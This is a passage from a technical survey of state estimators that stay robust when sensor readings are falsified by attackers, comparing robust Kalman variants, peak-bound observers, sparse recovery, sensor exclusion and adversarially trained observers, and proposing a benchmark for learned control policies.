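The paper's simulations agree with the bounds. With a budget of 0.5, the robust estimator had a much lower worst-case error than the Kalman version when ρ was small, and this advantage shrank as ρ grew. In a related example, a small neural network showed roughly the same trade-off as the linear estimator. The attack on the network used an approximate search, so its true worst-case error may be higher than reported.

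Another simulation imitated sensor drift by adding a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 and a ten-step cycle. The ordinary Kalman filter was the most accurate before the drift was added, but the robust filter then did substantially better than the Kalman filter and slightly better than a mixed design tuned for this drift. It also beat the H∞ filter, a classical design that limits the worst-case amplification of disturbances. A constant offset would have been a harder test, because a sine wave averages to zero over each cycle and even the tank's ordinary filter shrinks a ten-step oscillation to about a third of its size.

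### Designing for a noisier sensor

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, consider an estimator whose designer has misjudged the sensor noise. They measure a filter's sensitivity by how fast its mean squared error rises with the noise variance R. For the tank, a filter with gain K has a sensitivity of K/(2 − K), which is 0.11 at a gain of 0.2 and 0.05 at a gain of 0.1. They prove that the lowest achievable sensitivity falls only if the engineer accepts a larger error under the expected noise. The Kalman filter has the smallest error, so it is the most sensitive of the filters that make this trade-off optimally.

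Their formula for the best compromise is the gain of a Kalman filter designed for a noisier sensor, so an engineer can harden a filter in this sense just by entering a larger R. The tank's gain of 0.1, for example, is optimal for R = 4.5 instead of R = 1. A filter with that gain is more accurate than the one designed for R = 1 once the real noise exceeds about 1.5 cm.

Al Makdah and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that followed a path using position measurements from a camera. The expected noise variance was 0.1, but their robust filter in effect assumed about 3.4. The vehicle tracked the path better with the Kalman filter at the expected variance, and better with the robust filter when the variance rose to 2.5. They also tested six filters on non-Gaussian errors from a driving simulator, where rain changed the camera's accuracy. The most accurate filter was again the most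 sensitive.

In Al Makdah and colleagues' model, the adversary changes only the noise covariance, so the error in each reading is still random and averages to zero. They point out that their measure captures the average harm over all such errors, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a single error chosen to do the most harm. The model fits rain on a camera well, but not an attacker who adds 2 cm to every reading.

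### Limiting what a stealthy attacker can do

To limit the stealthy attacks described earlier, Stafström and colleagues choose the observer gain K that minimises

γ + βγ̃

Here γ limits how strongly disturbances affect the error in normal operation, and γ̃ limits how strongly disturbances and false innovations together affect it under attack. The designer sets β according to how much the attack matters. Peak errors are hard to optimise directly, so the design uses H∞ bounds instead. Solving an equivalent convex problem then gives the best gain for any β.

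An estimator can always ignore the sensors by setting its gain to zero. Based on the figures in the worked example, its error bound would then be about 5.0 with or without an attack, because only disturbances would contribute. The Kalman filter's bound under attack is 19.37, almost four times as large.

Stafström and colleagues compared their design with Kalman filters on 100 randomly generated stable plants, each with two state variables and two sensors. Their observers brought the bound under attack closer to the normal bound, but usually made the normal bound larger. A larger β reduced the bound under attack further.

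In simulations of 1,000 random plants, each run for 100 seconds without an attack, the new observers had a lower median false-alarm rate than the Kalman filters. In many cases an engineer could lower the alarm threshold by a quarter without causing many more false alarms. In the worked example, this would reduce the Kalman filter's bound under attack from 19.37 to about 15.8.

The design works only for plants that are stable on their own. In the tank, the stealthy error grows without limit at any positive gain, so a lower gain only slows the growth. With a gain of 0.1, the attacker needs about 116 steps instead of 60 to cause an error of 40 cm. For unstable plants, Stafström and colleagues suggest stabilising the plant first with a local controller. That controller needs measurements the attacker can't alter, so the defence again depends on at least some trustworthy sensors.

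### Recovering the state when some sensors lie

If some sensors are uncorrupted, an estimator may be able to recover the state however large the false readings are. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi studied when this is possible in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012). According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), they established that an estimator can recover the state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the plant is "2q-sparse observable". The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) defines this to mean that if any 2q sensors are removed, the rest still determine the state.

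The tank example shows why the number is 2q rather than q. If one level sensor reports 50 cm and another reports 55 cm, either could be false. A third sensor reveals which one is, because the two correct readings will agree. With four sensors, two of them manipulated, the false readings can also agree with each other, leaving the estimator with two equally plausible pairs. It takes five sensors to tolerate two manipulated ones.

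The basic result applies to linear plants without noise, and later work extended it to noise and modelling errors. The survey's version also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. The survey's justification is that taking over a sensor takes time, and an attacker who has done so will probably keep control of it.

Finding the manipulated sensors can take a lot of computation. Checking every group of 3 among 10 sensors requires 120 checks, but checking every group of 10 among 50 requires about 10 billion. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* checks every group and cites a faster method that uses satisfiability solvers, programs that search for a consistent way to label statements true or false.

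That paper applies the recovery condition to learned controllers in mobile-phone networks that have a separate safety mechanism. It warns that the safety guarantee can fail suddenly even when estimation accuracy declines gradually. For example, if a monitor allows pumping only while the estimated level is below a fixed limit, a slightly larger error can make it approve an unsafe command.

### Finding the bad sensor and dropping it

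Andersson and Dán also exclude suspect sensors, but their cart-pole does not meet the recovery condition even for one manipulated sensor. Without the wheel encoder and the camera, only the motion sensor remains, and the cart's position can't be determined from acceleration and angular velocity alone. Their method can still succeed against particular attacks by using the pattern of alarms and the readings from before the attack.

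How quickly the method comes to suspect a sensor depends on the alarm. Andersson and Dán tuned theirs to have a false-positive rate below 5% and assumed that it misses 30% of attacks. Suppose the encoder has a 10% chance of being compromised. If it were the only sensor involved and successive alarms were independent, one alarm would raise this to about 61% and another to 96%. (The full method allows for dependence between alarms and for several sensors feeding the same part of the state.)

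A step without an alarm would lower the 10% to about 3%, so the compromised sensor would look more trustworthy the longer a stealthy attacker avoided the alarm.

Probing would not help much against that attacker either. The version tuned on simulated attacks probed a sensor only when the sensor's probability of being compromised was between 50% and 59%, and a version tuned on normal runs never probed. Probing also requires a nonlinear plant. In the tank, a command moves the predictions made with and without a suspect sensor by the same amount, so no command can help tell them apart.

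The tests covered a wide range of attacks, though all used fixed biases. Each simulation lasted 10 seconds. In one scenario, the encoder gave false readings from 3 to 6 seconds and the motion sensor from 4 to 7 seconds. In the hardest scenario, the attacker falsified the encoder for one second, then the motion sensor for two, then the camera for one. Both versions of the new method failed less often than the baselines in every attack scenario. The probing version did better than the passive one, especially when several sensors were compromised. For instance, when the encoder attack ended at 6 seconds, the probing version stopped flagging the encoder as compromised sooner. Without an attack, no method dropped the pole, and the new method did not increase the control error.

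A fixed bias is fairly easy to recognise. The encoder attack added 0.5 to both the position and velocity readings. If the cart were really moving faster by 0.5, its position would shift by a further 0.5 every second, but the position offset stayed constant. An attacker who knew the plant model could remove this contradiction by increasing the position offset to match the false velocity. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method would withstand an adaptive attack.

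### Training an observer against an attacker

An engineer can also train an attacker and an observer against each other. In 2018, Gupta and Yang took a pre-trained policy for balancing a pole, kept it fixed and trained two networks around it. The attacker changed one of the five readings, the sine of the pole's angle, to reduce the policy's reward, and the observer changed the policy's input to restore the reward.

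The policy could earn at most 80 in a run of 1,000 steps. Without an observer, the adversary learned to make the pole fall early, but adding one usually brought the reward back to nearly 80 when the permitted perturbations were small. Gupta and Yang tried limits of about 0.016, 0.032 and 0.063 on the change in the sine, and report that the observer fails if the adversary can make large enough changes.

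The adversary may not have had enough time to find its best attack. It needed about 1,900 runs against the unprotected policy, most of them close to 1,000 steps long. In the alternating version of the joint training, it had only 15,000 steps per turn, or about 15 full runs, before the observer changed. It kept what it had learned between turns, but training a new adversary against the finished observer, with no time limit, would have been a stronger test. Gupta and Yang also note that this kind of training may not converge when both sides are neural networks.

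The observer earns reward whenever the policy takes the right action, so in effect it becomes an extra part of the policy and doesn't have to recover the true state. That makes its task easier, but an operator may not be able to interpret its output as an angle and check it.

ARMOR, the drone defence by Dash and colleagues, does not train two networks against each other. A teacher encoder trains with information about the attack that a real drone would not have, and the policy learns from the encoder's output. A student encoder then learns to reproduce this output from past sensor data alone. Dash and colleagues report that ARMOR performs better under unseen attacks and takes fewer resources to train than repeated adversarial training. But the policy has to train with the encoder, so an engineer can't simply add it to an existing policy.

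An attacker may also interfere while the engineer is collecting data for the plant model. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) gives error bounds for learning a model from such data when the probability of an attack at each step is below one half. The estimate becomes accurate only if the effects of past attacks also fade quickly enough. In a simulation with 100 state variables, the paper's method was more accurate than least squares when attacks occurred in 10% or 30% of steps. However, these attacks disturb the plant itself and do not falsify the sensor readings. The method might give a filter a better model, but it doesn't address false readings.

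### A test through the whole chain

The table compares what the main methods assume about the sensors and what used the resulting estimate in their tests.

| Method | Readings the attacker can alter | What used the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Robust weights, *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* | All, within a total budget | Nothing |
| Design for a noisier sensor, Al Makdah and colleagues | All, by changing the noise variance | Linear-quadratic regulator |
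| Peak-bounds observer, Stafström and colleagues | All, below the alarm threshold | Safety filter with a fixed preferred command |
| Dropping suspect sensors, Andersson and Dán | Any, though at least one sensor was honest at every moment in the tests | Linear-quadratic regulator |
| Trained observer, Gupta and Yang | One of five | Fixed learned policy |

The recovery condition assumes that at most q sensors are compromised. It is a theoretical result, so it involves no particular policy. ARMOR used a learned policy, but that policy was trained for ARMOR's own encoder. None of these experiments shows which estimator would best protect a given learned policy.

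An experimenter could compare estimators by fixing the weights of one trained policy and changing only what comes between the sensors and the policy. The options would be no estimator, an ordinary Kalman filter, a filter with a lower gain, a filter that drops suspect sensors and a learned denoiser. The policy should train on true states with generic random errors, so that it isn't adapted to any one estimator. Every version should have the same sensors and past commands, or an estimator might perform better only because it had an extra sensor. The cart-pole with three sensors would be a good first test. The peak-bounds observer would need a second, stable plant, such as a heated room.

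In every version, the attacker should control the same sensors, starting with one and ending with all of them, and face the same limit on each reading. A separate set of runs could remove that limit and require only that the attacker not trigger a common alarm.

Sun and colleagues describe an attacker suited to this test, which knows the policy and all its defences and can practise on a clean copy of the environment. The attacker should also know the estimator's current estimate and which sensors the estimator has marked as suspect. It should use reinforcement learning to reduce the policy's reward, because gradients alone may miss the effect of a decision to either keep a sensor or drop it entirely. If the estimator is randomised, the attacker should average over many draws.

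Attacks that target only the policy are not enough to test an estimator. *MDRC* (2026), a defence that recovers corrupted readings for traffic-signal control, includes attacks it calls adaptive, which use readings optimised to change the policy's action or exploit its estimates of future reward. In the test proposed here, the attacker would instead optimise the sensor reading for the effect it has on the plant after passing through both the estimator and the policy.

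The experimenter should give each attacker the same amount of training and repeat the training several times. Each estimator should also face constant offsets and the best attacks found against the other estimators, and be scored on its worst result across all the attacks. This would prevent a poorly optimised adaptive attack from making a defence look strong, which probably happened with the denoiser of Xiong and colleagues. The main measures should be lost reward and how often the pole falls, because a small estimation error may do more harm than a large one.

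If only one of the three sensors is compromised, the filter that discards suspect readings has the best chance of keeping a clear advantage over raw readings. If all three are compromised and the attacker can sustain a consistent offset, a lower gain will probably only delay the damage. If the policy did just as well on raw readings with only one sensor compromised, the case for a separate estimator would be much weaker, because an estimator has the most correct readings to use in that situation.
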